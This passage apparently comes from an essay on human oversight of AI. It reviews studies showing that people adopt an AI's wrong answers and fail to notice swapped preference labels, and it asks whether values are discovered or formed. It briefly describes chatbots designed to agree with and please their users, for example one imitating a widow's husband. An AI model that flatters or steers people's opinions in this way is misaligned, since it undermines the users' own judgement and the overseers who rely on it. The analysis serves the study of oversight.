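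When an attribute has no name, it is safest for the tester to record her reaction before reading the critique. She can then see whether the critique explained her reaction or replaced it. A critic that must argue both for and against an output is also more likely to mention something she felt but hadn't put into words, such as a letter's cold tone.

### Leaving the hardest judgements to people

If written criteria and AI judges do worst where a value is hardest to put into words, developers could leave those cases to people, but people may rely on the AI most in those same cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions chosen because they most needed human judgement. The AI got 76 of them wrong. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right, but the 5-point gain where it was wrong could have been due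 to chance. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Deferring to people is therefore of little use unless they judge before they see the AI's answer.

An overseer's unaided judgement may also be weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiments to the task of comparing chatbot answers for training. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One person had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, praised it for its specific and accurate information.

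This suggests that many of the preferences were too slight for people to remember or defend. It does not mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because real labelling systems don't swap people's answers. Slight preferences matter because they decide the close cases. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train a reward model, reversing the closest cases removed almost all of what the model learned, while reversing the clearest ones left most of it intact.

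### Are values discovered or formed?

Wu argues that people often construct a preference when asked for one, in ways that depend on the wording and setting, instead of recalling one they already have. If so, averaging more answers won't recover the true preference, because every answer to the same question may have the same bias and there may be no earlier preference to recover. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed may also reflect people forming their standards as they grade.

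Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, treat values as deeper than momentary preferences and as something each person must discover for herself. This makes it easy to define a mistake as an action that does not fit a value the person already had. On their view, someone who says "it wasn't me" about a message she sent has discovered such a mismatch. But if people form their values as they go, she may instead have formed a new standard after the quarrel that followed her message.

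Each description seems to fit some cases. The café regular disliked the refit before anyone mentioned an echo, so carpet would restore something she had valued all along. The widow had no view about talking to a chatbot that imitates her husband, because nobody had offered her one before. Her opinion will depend partly on how the company designs the chatbot and on what it shows her first. She may have no earlier value against which to check that opinion.

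Her verdict can still be called correct, but only on the basis of how she reached it. She might ask whether she would keep that verdict after learning how the chatbot was designed to please her, spending some weeks without it, and talking to people who had never used it. Most of Cheng and colleagues' participants would probably be less sure of themselves if they learned that the chatbot had been designed to agree with them. This test is harder to apply than checking an answer against a key, and a persuasive enough system could influence the reflection too. An overseer therefore does better to decide before the system is running who will judge it, what they will compare it with, and which of the judges will avoid using it until they evaluate it.
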